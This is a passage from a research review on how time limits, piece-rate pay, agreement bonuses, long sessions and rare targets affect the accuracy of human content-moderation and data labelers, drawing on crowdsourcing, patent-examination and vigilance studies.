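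Frakes and Wasserman analyzed more than a million patent applications that about 9,000 examiners decided between 2002 and 2012. Overall, examiners granted 68% of applications. As examiners rose from the lowest grade to the highest, their time per application halved and the share they granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. The lower estimate accounts for years of experience. Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, so the results don't simply reflect that some examiners are always more lenient than others. Promoted examiners are also unlikely to have received better inventions, because supervisors usually assign applications within a field at random.

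Besides changing the time allowance, the last two promotion steps let examiners sign off some or all of their decisions without a colleague's review. But in the analysis that accounts for experience, 6.6 of the 10.3 points came before either of these steps. Promoted examiners also did less of the most time-consuming work. They contributed a smaller share of the earlier inventions cited in the patents they granted, and they rejected fewer applications as obvious. Such rejections often require piecing together several earlier documents, none of which describes the whole invention.

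Frakes and Wasserman had no record of the correct decisions for a million applications, so they looked at what happened to the same inventions in Europe and Japan. The patent offices there apply similar standards but spend more on each application. After promotions that gave US examiners less time, the patents they granted were less likely to succeed at both foreign offices. This suggests that at least some of the extra grants were mistakes. The legal website Jotwell's review of Frakes and Wasserman's research adds that applicants were no more likely to appeal rejections by time-pressed examiners. The additional errors therefore seem to be mostly wrongful grants.

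The errors lean this way because the law treats an application as patentable until the examiner gives a reason why it is not. An examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason has to grant it. A rejection also needs a written argument, while a grant needs almost no justification. A vague rejection wouldn't save much time, because the applicant could answer it and the examiner would have to take up the case again.

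If a moderation form makes removing a post more work than passing it, moderators face the same pressure, so a tighter time limit should make them miss more harmful posts too. The effect will probably differ in size, because patent examiners spend hours on each application and must search for evidence outside it.

### Why slow answers are often wrong

Employers can easily record how long each label takes, but slower labels aren't necessarily more accurate. Lim and colleagues analyzed an earlier dataset in which 2,571 people had labeled small pictures without a time limit. On average, 2,425 of them spent longer on pictures they got wrong than on pictures they got right, while only 118 showed the opposite pattern. This is probably because difficult pictures take longer and cause more mistakes.

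Lim and colleagues suggest that a time limit may reduce accuracy only slightly on such pictures, because people would get some of them wrong anyway. The results for Japanese handwriting fit this idea, but those for clothes do not. A person's slow answers can be less accurate than their quick ones and still be more accurate than if they had hurried on the same items.

Suppose a labeler judges easy posts in 5 seconds with 95% accuracy and hard ones in 10 seconds with 75% accuracy. If she had only 5 seconds for the hard posts, her accuracy on them would fall to 60%. Her manager sees from her records that her slow verdicts are less accurate, so he imposes a 5-second limit. If a fifth of the posts are hard, her overall accuracy falls from 91% to 88%. The records were correct, but the manager compared easy posts with hard ones instead of comparing her accuracy on the same posts at two speeds.

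The relation between time and accuracy also varies from item to item. Venanzi and colleagues examined 13 web links relevant to a name in a news article. Workers who took longer were clearly more accurate on three links and clearly less accurate on two. For the other eight, the relation was weaker. A link for "Switzerland" was easy to judge at a glance, but "Southern Avenue" was so ambiguous that a worker might have to open the page.

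Labelers also work at different speeds, and Parrish and colleagues found no correlation between how long a judge usually took and how often the judge was right. Faster work isn't necessarily careless, since speed can come from practice. In the careful group that Chang and colleagues studied, people labeled the first half of the clothing pictures in 4 minutes and 5 seconds and the second half in 2 minutes and 53 seconds, while their accuracy rose from 73.7% to 80%.

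Response times can still be useful if an employer allows for differences between items. Venanzi and colleagues' software estimates a plausible time range for each item and gives less weight to labels from workers who often answer outside it. On the datasets they tested, the combined labels were up to 11% more accurate than those from existing methods.

Response times can also help identify difficult posts. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, showed 1,854 Americans pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post was more likely to break a given policy. There was no time limit, and the median decision took 11.2 seconds. When both posts used the same slur, or neither used one, people took 4.5 seconds longer on average. They could not decide by comparing the slurs and had to look at other features, such as the topic or who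 was speaking.

Three AI models also produced more intermediate reasoning on these pairs. Davidson suggests that unusually long reasoning could flag posts for human review. A platform might also use it to give moderators more time on those posts, although the experiment did not measure whether extra time makes verdicts more accurate.

### When a limit is likely to hurt

None of these experiments randomly varied how fast people had to decide whether a post or a chatbot's answer was harmful. Davidson used hateful posts but set no time limit. Shevchenko and colleagues limited the reading time for text that an AI model had altered, but participants judged whether it was true. The effect of a time limit on harm labels therefore has to be inferred from other tasks.

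How tight a time limit is depends on how long people take without one. A 60-second limit is generous if they need 17 seconds on average, but more than half of the untimed answers in Sultan and colleagues' pilot took longer than the six-second limit they set. Even a limit that people rarely reach can change how they work. Rahbariasl's participants exceeded the 30-second limit for judging excerpts only about 3% of the time, yet they spent 10.4 seconds per excerpt, compared with 12.7 when the limit was 60 seconds.

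It also matters whether the limit applies to each item or to the average. In *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, observers compared pairs of faces under a flexible time target, so they could spend longer on some pairs than on others. They were less accurate with a target of one second than with two or four. With the one-second target, they took longer than a second on about a quarter of the decisions, and these were no less accurate than the rest. A moderator who must average 30 seconds per post can pass a holiday photo in three seconds and spend a minute on a threat, which a strict 30-second cutoff would not allow.

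Time limits should reduce accuracy more when the labeler has more to read. In Rahbariasl's experiment, cutting the limit from 60 seconds to 15 lowered discrimination from 1.27 to 1.01 on full articles, but only from 1.31 to 1.24 on excerpts. Shortening the text may therefore be a better way to save time than shortening the limit. However, the algorithm that chose the excerpts was trained on the official relevance judgments, which gave it unusually good guidance about what to show. If an excerpt from a chatbot's answer left out the one dangerous sentence, more time wouldn't help the labeler find it.

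A time limit can also keep people from looking for evidence outside the item. Patent examiners searched less when they had fewer hours. A link for "Southern Avenue" could be hard to judge without opening it. A moderator may need to read earlier messages to tell a threat from a joke between friends. Without time for that, the labeler has to judge the words alone, and other hurried labelers will be missing the same information.

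**Policy complexity.** Time limits probably reduce accuracy more when a rule requires several steps of reasoning than when a labeler can apply it at a glance. The drop in obviousness rejections suggests this, as does the extra time Davidson's participants needed when they could no longer decide based on a slur alone. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on length because none of the experiments compared a short policy with a long one under the same time limit.

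Labelers who are short of time should favor whichever verdict takes less work, as patent examiners seem to have done. A fair test of a time limit therefore has to use the real form, with every reason and category that labelers normally fill in. If the real form requires a written reason for removing a post but the test offers two equally easy buttons, the limit could look harmless in the test yet lead labelers to miss more harmful posts in real work.

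## Does paying per item, or paying little, change the labels?

A piece rate can make labelers hurry even without a time limit, because working faster raises their hourly earnings. The form of pay doesn't determine the amount, and most experiments have varied only one of the two. The effect of piece rates matters because many labeling platforms still pay by the task. *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with a Yale sociologist, covers the Venezuelans who took up this work during their country's economic collapse. Similar terms are now spreading to doctors and lawyers.

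### What hurrying is worth

Take a labeler who earns $0.05 an item. If she spends 20 seconds on each, she judges 180 items and earns $9 an hour. At 10 seconds each, she judges 360 and earns $18. Suppose she gets 5% of items wrong at the slower pace and 12% at the faster one, and her employer audits 2% of her work. An hour of careful work then produces 180 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.18 detected errors on average, and an hour of fast work produces 360 × 0.12 × 0.02 = 0.864. Hurrying earns her $9 more and adds 0.684 detected errors, so care pays only if each detected error costs her more than

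$9 ÷ 0.684 = $13.16

The penalty would have to be about 263 times the price of an item. If the employer only withheld pay for items the audit found wrong, the worker's gain from hurrying would shrink by three cents an hour. A higher piece rate wouldn't help either. At $0.10 an item, hurrying would earn her an extra $18, and the penalty would have to be $26.32.

The example assumes that the labeler cares only about money and that an audit would detect carelessness. But if only 1% of the queue is unacceptable, someone who approves every item without reading it, at two seconds each, earns $90 an hour and still has a lower error rate than the careful labeler.

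In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed jobs with several parts, some of which the employer can measure better than others. In labeling, the employer can count items exactly but can check care only through an occasional audit. Rereading an item leaves less time to label others, so the more an employer pays per item, the more a labeler loses by rereading. The employer may then do better with a fixed wage, which doesn't reward care but doesn't reduce a careful labeler's pay either. The argument depends on people being willing to do reasonably good work without a specific reward for it, and on someone noticing if they do almost nothing.

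### More money for the same work

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2009) paid online workers different amounts to put traffic pictures in the right order. Workers who were paid more did more of the task but did it no better. The Pennsylvania Gazette reported that such results made Watts doubt that high pay ensures high-quality work.

Grady and Lease (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Document Relevance Assessment with Mechanical Turk*, got a similar result with labels. Workers judged whether news articles were relevant to a topic, for one or two cents per article. At each rate, 69.5% of 200 judgments matched the official ones. Workers paid two cents wrote much longer comments, so they may have put in more effort, but their judgments were no more accurate. Some people worked at both rates, which makes the comparison less clear, and the rates differed by only one cent.

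More money did help in an experiment by Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. They inserted 20 spelling mistakes into an article of 500 to 700 words and asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to find them. The job paid $0.50. After accepting it, some workers learned that they would get another $1 however well they did, and they found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers who got no bonus.

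Ho and colleagues think this happened because workers on the platform are never sure of being paid. A customer can reject their work, which costs them the fee and lowers the approval rating that they need to get other jobs. When the team promised payment to anyone who found at least one mistake, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer than those who had no such promise. The team describes the worker's choice like this:

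expected gain = p × P(accepted) + b × P(bonus) − cost of the effort

Here p is the basic pay and b is the bonus. Both probabilities are the worker's own guesses, and both rise with the quality of the work. Higher basic pay makes extra effort worthwhile only if the worker believes better work is more likely to be accepted. In many earlier experiments, the task was easy or the instructions may have shown workers what was good enough, which could explain why higher pay made no difference.

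This also qualifies the worked example. Losing the pay for a whole batch of 300 items over a few bad labels would cost the labeler $15, more than the penalty required. Losing access to the platform would cost far more, especially for someone with few other ways to earn a living. Badly paid workers can therefore have strong reasons to be careful, provided they think the employer can recognize careless work.

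A change in pay may matter more than the level of pay. Yin, Chen and Sun found in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* that the size of a quality bonus alone affected neither effort nor quality. But when workers did two similar tasks in a row, quality rose if the second bonus was larger and fell if it was smaller. Former staff have said that rates on Remotasks go up and down with the supply of workers. On such a platform, labels might get worse after each cut, even if a new worker would have been satisfied with the lower rate. The experiment covered only two consecutive tasks, so it can't show how long the effect lasts.

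### When a quality bonus helps

Ho and colleagues also offered some of the proofreaders the extra $1 only if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. These proofreaders did about as well as those who got the dollar unconditionally, and cost $0.97 each on average instead of $1.50.

A threshold of 25% worked roughly as well as one of 75%, but a threshold of 100% brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up on reaching it. The size of the bonus mattered more than the exact threshold. Adding five cents to the $0.50 had little effect, but workers found about 1.4 more mistakes for each additional dollar.

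In a second task, workers looked at 20 pairs of pictures and said whether the two pictures in each pair were identical. Workers who could earn a bonus for getting 80% right did better than those on any other scheme, including those who received the same total without conditions. But bonuses made no clear difference when people copied out handwriting or transcribed short recordings of speakers with heavy accents. The handwriting was mostly easy, and workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right. They got only 75.4% right on the recordings, but trying harder apparently did not help people make out the words.

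Judging harmful content probably involves both kinds of difficulty. Finding one dangerous sentence in a long chatbot answer is like proofreading, and a bonus could persuade a labeler to read to the end. Recognizing a coded slur she has never seen is more like understanding an unfamiliar accent. Ho and colleagues suggest running a small pilot at fixed pay and checking whether workers who take longer do better. If they don't, a bonus is unlikely to help. The pilot should compare different people on the same items, because a labeler's slowest answers are often on the hardest ones.

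In the proofreading experiment, workers earned the bonus by finding mistakes, and the team counted only the real mistakes they found. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether workers also reported more correctly spelled words as mistakes. A bonus for finding violations could well cause more false alarms unless workers were also penalized for false alarms.

Bonuses can also encourage extra work that doesn't make labels more accurate. Grady and Lease offered one group of workers two extra cents for explaining their judgments well, whether or not the judgments were right. These workers' comments were more than twice as long as those in an otherwise identical batch without the bonus, but accuracy was 64% instead of 70.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

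### Per item, per mark or per minute

Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013), in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, varied the form of pay while keeping hourly earnings similar. Their 356 workers searched graphs of stars' brightness for the small dips that occur when a planet passes in front of a star. A graph could contain several dips or none, and workers drew a box around each one they saw. The team knew the right answers because astronomers had inserted artificial dips into some of the graphs and the rest had none. It randomly assigned workers to be paid per graph, per box or per minute, regardless of whether their boxes were right.

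| | Per graph | Per box | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | $0.0331 | $0.0197 | $0.08 |
| Average hourly earnings | $5.58 | $4.80 | $4.80 |
| Seconds per graph | 21 | 28 | 35 |
| Boxes per graph | 1.38 | 1.90 | 1.35 |
| Boxes that were wrong | 34.0% | 36.5% | 28.7% |
| Dips missed | 54.6% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
| Cost per graph | 3.3 cents | 3.7 cents | 4.6 cents |

Workers paid by the minute spent over 60% longer on each graph than those paid by the graph, missed fewer dips and drew fewer wrong boxes. Those paid by the box drew the most boxes and got the largest share of them wrong. Mao and colleagues suspect these workers weren't necessarily being dishonest, since a person paid for each dip may sincerely see more of them in an ambiguous graph. On the hardest graphs, workers paid by the box and unpaid volunteers who had searched the same data found the most dips, while workers paid by the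 graph found the fewest.

For harmful content, this suggests that a piece rate would lead labelers to miss more violations, mainly subtle ones, and that paying for each violation found would add false alarms. The study is the most direct evidence on the form of pay, but its task involved no disturbing material and no written policy. The differences were also moderate, even though pay didn't depend on quality. But the team prevented the crudest abuses by requiring at least five seconds per graph, allowing at most eight boxes and ending the session after three minutes of inactivity. Fear of rejection probably helped too, since many workers said they had stopped early because they weren't sure their work was good enough.

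The labels were better under per-minute pay, but they cost the team about 40% more per graph than under per-graph pay. An employer could have spent that extra money on second opinions instead, but those would be worse value if hurried workers all missed the same faint dips.

### Flags that cost the labeler money

If a labeler is paid per item and has to fill in a form each time she flags one, she loses earnings while she fills it in. In the worked example, a form that takes 20 seconds costs her as much as she earns from one item. On an hourly wage, the same form takes effort but doesn't reduce her pay.

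Survey respondents avoid answers that create more work for them, even when no money is at stake. Frauke Kreuter, Stephanie Eckman and other survey researchers compared asking follow-up questions right after each "yes" with holding them until respondents had answered all the opening questions. People said yes less often in the first version, where they could learn that a "yes" led to more questions. Beck and colleagues' online workers similarly flagged figures less often when they had to type in a correction for each one they flagged.

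A piece rate should strengthen this tendency, but the planet experiment found no evidence that it does. Drawing a box took time, which lost money only for workers paid per graph, yet they drew slightly more boxes than workers paid per minute. They also placed the boxes less accurately, which suggests they were worse at distinguishing planet signals from the rest of the graph, rather than more reluctant to mark them. However, a box takes only moments to draw, while a moderation form with a menu of rules and a written reason takes longer. An experiment could test whether this difference matters by comparing both forms of pay on short and long versions of such a form.

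### Paying for agreement

Employers who don't know the right answers sometimes pay labelers for agreeing with one another. When most items are acceptable, this can reward people for not reading. Suppose 1% of a queue is unacceptable, and the other labelers each catch 90% of those items and wrongly flag 2% of the rest. A labeler who passes everything unread will match a randomly chosen colleague on 97.1% of items. If she reads as carefully as they do and her errors are independent of theirs, she will match on only 95.9%, because her colleague won't flag some of the items she flags.

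The incentive also penalizes labelers for reporting what others miss. If a labeler spots a threat in the last paragraph of a long post but expects that 70% of her colleagues stopped reading before it, she will match more of them by marking the post as acceptable. Her vote then adds to the majority's error.

In practice, paying for agreement has also improved accuracy. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, John Horton, Daniel Chen and Aaron Shaw compared 14 social and financial incentives on Mechanical Turk. Two worked clearly best, according to their summary in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). One penalized workers for disagreeing with others. The other, the "Bayesian truth serum", asked workers to predict how others would answer and rewarded answers that turned out to be more common than predicted. The control group averaged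 2.08 correct answers, and each of these two incentives raised the average by almost half an answer. Purely social incentives had no measurable effect.

These workers could hardly coordinate, so trying to find the right answer was probably the easiest way to match the others. It is no longer the easiest way when one answer is nearly always right, or when everybody knows that colleagues skip the end. The truth serum partly solves this, because an answer earns nothing extra for being popular if everyone expects it to be. A labeler who has spotted an overlooked threat could then gain by flagging it, if enough others have spotted it too.

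### Handing the work to a language model

Workers paid per item can also save time by having a language model do the task. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) used keystroke data and software that detects machine-written text to estimate that 33 to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers did this when asked to summarize texts.

Newer estimates vary widely by platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025. They suspected participants of using a model if they had copied questions out and pasted longer text back in, had pasted something for every open question, or admitted it. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Pay can't explain the gap, because both groups earned $1.25 for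 the survey. A longer survey on Prolific did not lead to more suspected use.

Saving time may not be the main motive either. The suspected users took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six. This casts doubt on treating unusually fast completion as a sign of model use, as many researchers do. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had noticed model-written answers, and 28 of those named unusually fast completion as a clue.

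All these figures concern written answers, but a labeler often only clicks a button, and one of Xu and Malkin's results suggests that people may do this without paying attention. Only 67.4% of the suspected model users correctly answered a multiple-choice question testing their understanding of the survey, compared with 90.9% of the others, although leading models answered it easily. Xu and Malkin think that some people used a model for the writing but clicked through the multiple-choice questions carelessly. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected use fell to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of participants gave irrelevant answers or just said "yes" or "no".

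A label that a worker secretly gets from a model may still be correct. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers labeled texts from published studies, and language models agreed with the human coders more often than the crowd workers did. But labelers who consult the same model will repeat its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that a label is correct. If the task is to judge a chatbot's answers, the labels may also come from that same chatbot, so the check would not be independent.

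Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors had been fired for using AI in their work on improving OpenAI's models. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), a single project can involve more than 10,000 contractors, and one of them called AI use "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off". Reviewers may not use detection software, which is described as unreliable in their guidelines, so they look for repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very fast work. Dismissal is a far larger penalty than the $13.16 in the worked example, but these clues are of little use if a contractor only clicks on a label.

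### Who labels, and what they have to go on

A common objection to focusing on pay is that employers would gain more by choosing better labelers and writing clearer instructions. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested pay and instructions in one experiment. They showed 307 people photographs of 100 building entrances and asked whether each entrance was barrier-free for a wheelchair user. One group read only that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without help, a second got precise rules, such as that a ramp must have a handrail, and a third got an incomplete version of those rules. Half of the participants could also earn £3 on top of a base payment of £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

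Accuracy was 85.6% with the full rules, 76.8% with the incomplete ones and 74.9% with the general standard. The bonus made much less difference, with 80.1% accuracy for people who could earn it and 78.2% for the rest. It also slowed people down more. Those who could earn it spent 27% longer on each picture, while those given the full rules spent 15% longer than those given the general standard.

However, the comparison favors the rules because a researcher used those same rules to determine the correct answers. A participant who had never read about handrails could judge a ramp sensibly and still be marked wrong. The test is fair for an employer who wants labelers to follow a particular policy, but it overstates how much the rules help labelers identify entrances that a wheelchair user can get through.

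The bonus was also a weak incentive. Someone with an accuracy of 78% had about a 62% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right, compared with about 85% for someone with an accuracy of 86%. Improving that much would have raised a person's bonus by only 69 pence on average. The bonus helped most among people who had the full rules, the only group in which its effect was statistically significant. Extra effort seems to have been more useful to people who knew what to look for.

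In *Crowd IQ*, Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues (2012) gave Mechanical Turk workers questions from an intelligence test. Workers performed worse when the pay was either too low or too high, and groups of workers with high reputations did better than groups with low reputations.

Pay partly determines who takes the job, an effect most of the experiments deliberately excluded. Ho and colleagues told proofreaders about the bonus only after they had accepted the job, so that better workers couldn't all choose the better-paid version, as they could in an actual labor market. Grady and Lease warn that higher pay attracts spammers as well as serious workers. When some participants in Mao and colleagues' pilot earned over $30 an hour, word spread on online forums and drew in many more workers. An employer who raises pay without screening applicants may therefore get more spammers as well as more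 serious workers.

Cheap labelers can also end up costing more if much of their work is unusable. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers decided whether "they" in a sentence referred to one person or several, at a cost of $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers discarded the work of 23 of the 41 people, mostly for inattention and poor quality, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $68.75 and were right 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English, although the groups were too small to rule out chance.

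## Do verdicts drift over long sessions and monotonous queues?

Even with fair pay and no time limit, a labeler may judge the last post in a batch differently from the first. She may be tired or bored by then, but she may also have learned the task or be comparing the post with those she has just read. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, looked for such drift in the hate speech and offensive language labels that Kern and colleagues had collected for 3,000 tweets. Each of the 908 labelers had labeled up to 50 tweets in a batch.

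The later a tweet came in its batch, the less often people flagged it. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled "hate speech" and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled "offensive language". The rates started at roughly 31% and 59%, so people used the two labels about 9% and 8% less often by the end. The tweets had no agreed correct labels, so the drop could mean more misses, fewer false alarms or both.

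### One order for everyone

The tweets were in random order, but all 15 people who labeled a batch saw them in the same order. If milder tweets happened to land near the end of many batches, the rates would fall even if the labelers never changed. The uncertainty that Beck and colleagues report matches a calculation that treats all 44,550 labels as independent, whereas only 3,000 tweets could land early or late. Suppose that the share of people who call a tweet hateful has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across tweets. Positions from 1 to 50 have a standard deviation of 14.4, so chance placement would typically produce a slope of about

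30 ÷ (√3,000 × 14.4) = 0.038 points per position

Over a batch, that is a rise or fall of about 1.9 points. The 2.8-point drop in hate speech labels is not much larger. The drop in offensive language labels is about twice what chance would typically produce, so it is better evidence of real drift.

If the drift is real, its cause could be fatigue, boredom or context, meaning that the earlier tweets changed how people saw the later ones. Two of the five versions of the form offer a partial test. In one, people judged all 50 tweets for hate speech and then the same 50 for offensive language. In the other, they judged offensive language first. Tired labelers should drift most in the second round. Hate speech labels did fall by almost six points when they came second, but offensive language labels fell by less than one point.

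The overall rates fit fatigue a little better. People assigned each label less often when it came in the second round. The rate was 31.8% instead of 33.5% for hate speech, and 54.4% instead of 59.0% for offensive language. Kern and colleagues also trained classifiers on these labels and found the second-round labels for offensive language harder to predict than the first-round ones, which they suggest is because fatigue had made the labels worse. But someone who has just searched 50 tweets for hate speech may also find rudeness less offensive by comparison.

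Averages also don't show whether a change is spread across all labelers or concentrated in a few. The 9% drop in hate speech labels could mean that everyone became slightly stricter about evidence, or that one labeler in eleven had stopped flagging anything by the end. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes one crowd worker who sorted about the first 120 of 200 pictures almost perfectly and then deteriorated sharply, and another who declined in the second half of the session and partly recovered. The researchers picked these workers because they drifted, so the examples don't show how common such declines are.

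Beck and colleagues studied batches of only 50 tweets, while a moderator in Phoenix reviewed 400 posts a day. If the share of posts labeled as hate speech kept falling at the same rate, it would drop by 23 points over 400 posts, which is hard to believe. Beck and colleagues could not tell whether the effect grows or fades after the fiftieth tweet. Practice may even reverse it. In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018) cite three studies in which workers' labels became more reliable towards the end of a session. In their own analysis, they ignored the later tweets each person labeled to exclude the effects of fatigue.

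### Three students over ten weeks

The decline was steeper in a much longer job. For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The students worked through a training batch and seven batches of about 500 tweets between mid-March and late May.

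The team measured agreement with a version of kappa, a statistic that is 1 when labelers always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. If A is the share of pairs of labels that match and k is the number of possible labels, then

kappa = (A − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

Agreement between the students, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, this means two students chose the same label for about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end. Kappa for the whole dataset was 0.76, which researchers conventionally call excellent, so reporting only that figure would have hidden the decline.

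The students also began to repeat the same label more often. Their average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, most clearly for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as "autopilot", or labeling without much thought. However, runs also depend on how common each label is. Randomly ordered tweets with the dataset's final mix of labels would produce runs of about 1.6 on average. If later batches contained more neutral tweets, runs would grow even if the students stayed equally attentive.

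Speed doesn't explain the decline well. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. Agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, after the students' pace had levelled off. Longer tweets were no harder to agree on than short ones.

The time between the first and last student's verdicts on the same tweet was the best predictor of agreement. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labeled a tweet within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated them. In the last batch, the average gap was over 20 days. The team links this to university deadlines and exams, which led the students to spread their work over more days.

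This makes it hard to isolate the effect of the gap itself. Later batches had longer gaps, but they also came after weeks of repetitive work and at a busy time of year. The near-perfect agreement within a minute may also have another cause, because three students who reached the same tweet in the same minute may have been in the same room, where they could talk even though the software hid their labels from one another. And because the team measured only agreement, we can't tell from the figures in which direction the students erred, if they did.

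### How steady is one person's verdict?

An employer needs to know how much a labeler's verdicts normally vary before blaming a change on fatigue. For *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues asked 16 crowd workers to label 50 items in each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. Workers repeated their first verdict 74.4% of the time on offensive language and 74.2% of the time across all four tasks, and no worker scored above 81.5%. In an earlier experiment on hate speech, also with a gap of a few weeks, the rate was 74.5%.

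With two possible labels, a person who departs from her usual answer with probability e on each occasion will contradict herself at a rate of

2e(1 − e)

A rate of 25.6% implies that e is about 15%, so on posts like these, roughly one verdict in seven would differ from the labeler's own usual answer even without any drift. The figure is high partly because the team picked items on which earlier labelers had disagreed, so it would probably be lower in an ordinary queue. The study also had few workers, and some may not have been paying attention.

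Researchers rarely measure how consistently labelers repeat their own verdicts. Abercrombie and colleagues searched a database of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported this. Two of those papers compared different intervals between the first and second verdicts, and in both, consistency fell as the interval grew.

Repeated items can also show whether a labeler's verdicts changed within a session or between sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people judged whether contrastive phrases in research papers were annoying, and unknowingly judged 80 of them twice. One gave the same label both times for 61 of the 80 phrases, and the other did so for 67. The second person also called 5.6% of phrases from recent papers annoying in one batch and 10.0% in the next, on a different day. The rate stayed flat within each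 batch, which suggests that fatigue didn't cause the increase. The researchers had analyzed the first batch before the second began, so their findings may have influenced this labeler.

### Waiting for something rare

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators overlooked signals late in a watch. He had people stare at a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and about a quarter or more in the rest of a two-hour watch. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

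A double step in the vigilance test lasts only a moment, but a post stays on the screen until the moderator moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance tests and medical screening. The test is therefore a better model for monitoring live video than for reading posts.

People can miss a target because it is rare, even when they have plenty of time to look. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

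*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports on an experiment in which researchers added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workflow over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists later read the same scans in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

The rarity of each kind of target also matters. In an airport-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item, players spotted items that appeared in fewer than 0.15% of bags 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players may have missed the rarest items partly because they were less familiar with them, but a moderator who reliably catches common slurs might still overlook a kind of threat that she sees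 once a month.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Neither professional experience nor a tight time limit clearly affected this shift. The true average is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data.

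Here too, c may be higher because some people answer too fast, not because they demand more evidence. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people sped up when targets were rare, but caught many of their own misses if they could take back an answer. In later experiments with other kinds of pictures, people still missed many rare targets despite having that option. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people about their thoughts during a search and concluded that inattention causes most of the misses.

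Inattention alone can raise c. The labeler in the earlier example accepted the default of "acceptable" on one item in six without reading it. This raises her c from 0.39 to about 0.73, even though she judges the items she does read exactly as before.

### When rarity widens the category

Rarity can also have the opposite effect, leading people to apply a label more broadly. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each one was blue. As blue dots became rarer over the session, people began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they began to object to innocuous ones. This happened even when the researchers warned people about the effect or paid them to resist it.

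The two effects predict opposite errors when harm is rare. Take the labeler who catches 90% of unacceptable items and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable ones, and give her 10,000 items of which 1% are unacceptable. The table shows what happens if her criterion moves by 0.4 either way while her discrimination stays the same:

| | Stricter about evidence | Unchanged | Wider idea of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
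| Misses among 100 unacceptable items | 19 | 10 | 5 |
| False alarms among 9,900 acceptable items | 70 | 198 | 486 |
| Accuracy | 99.1% | 97.9% | 95.1% |

Labelers who become stricter about what counts as harmful let more harm through, even as their accuracy score improves. If their idea of harm widens instead, users lose hundreds of acceptable posts, and a classifier trained on the labels learns to block similar ones.

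### What decides between the two effects

When targets are rare, people come to need more evidence before they say "yes", and the size of this shift depends a lot on whether they are told if each answer was right. Someone who says "no" to nearly everything and hears that she is nearly always right learns that targets are rare. Without this feedback, she may wonder whether she says "no" too often. In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, feedback after every item increased the shift by almost one standard deviation. Feedback after a whole block of items had no clear effect, but all the evidence on that came from a single publication.

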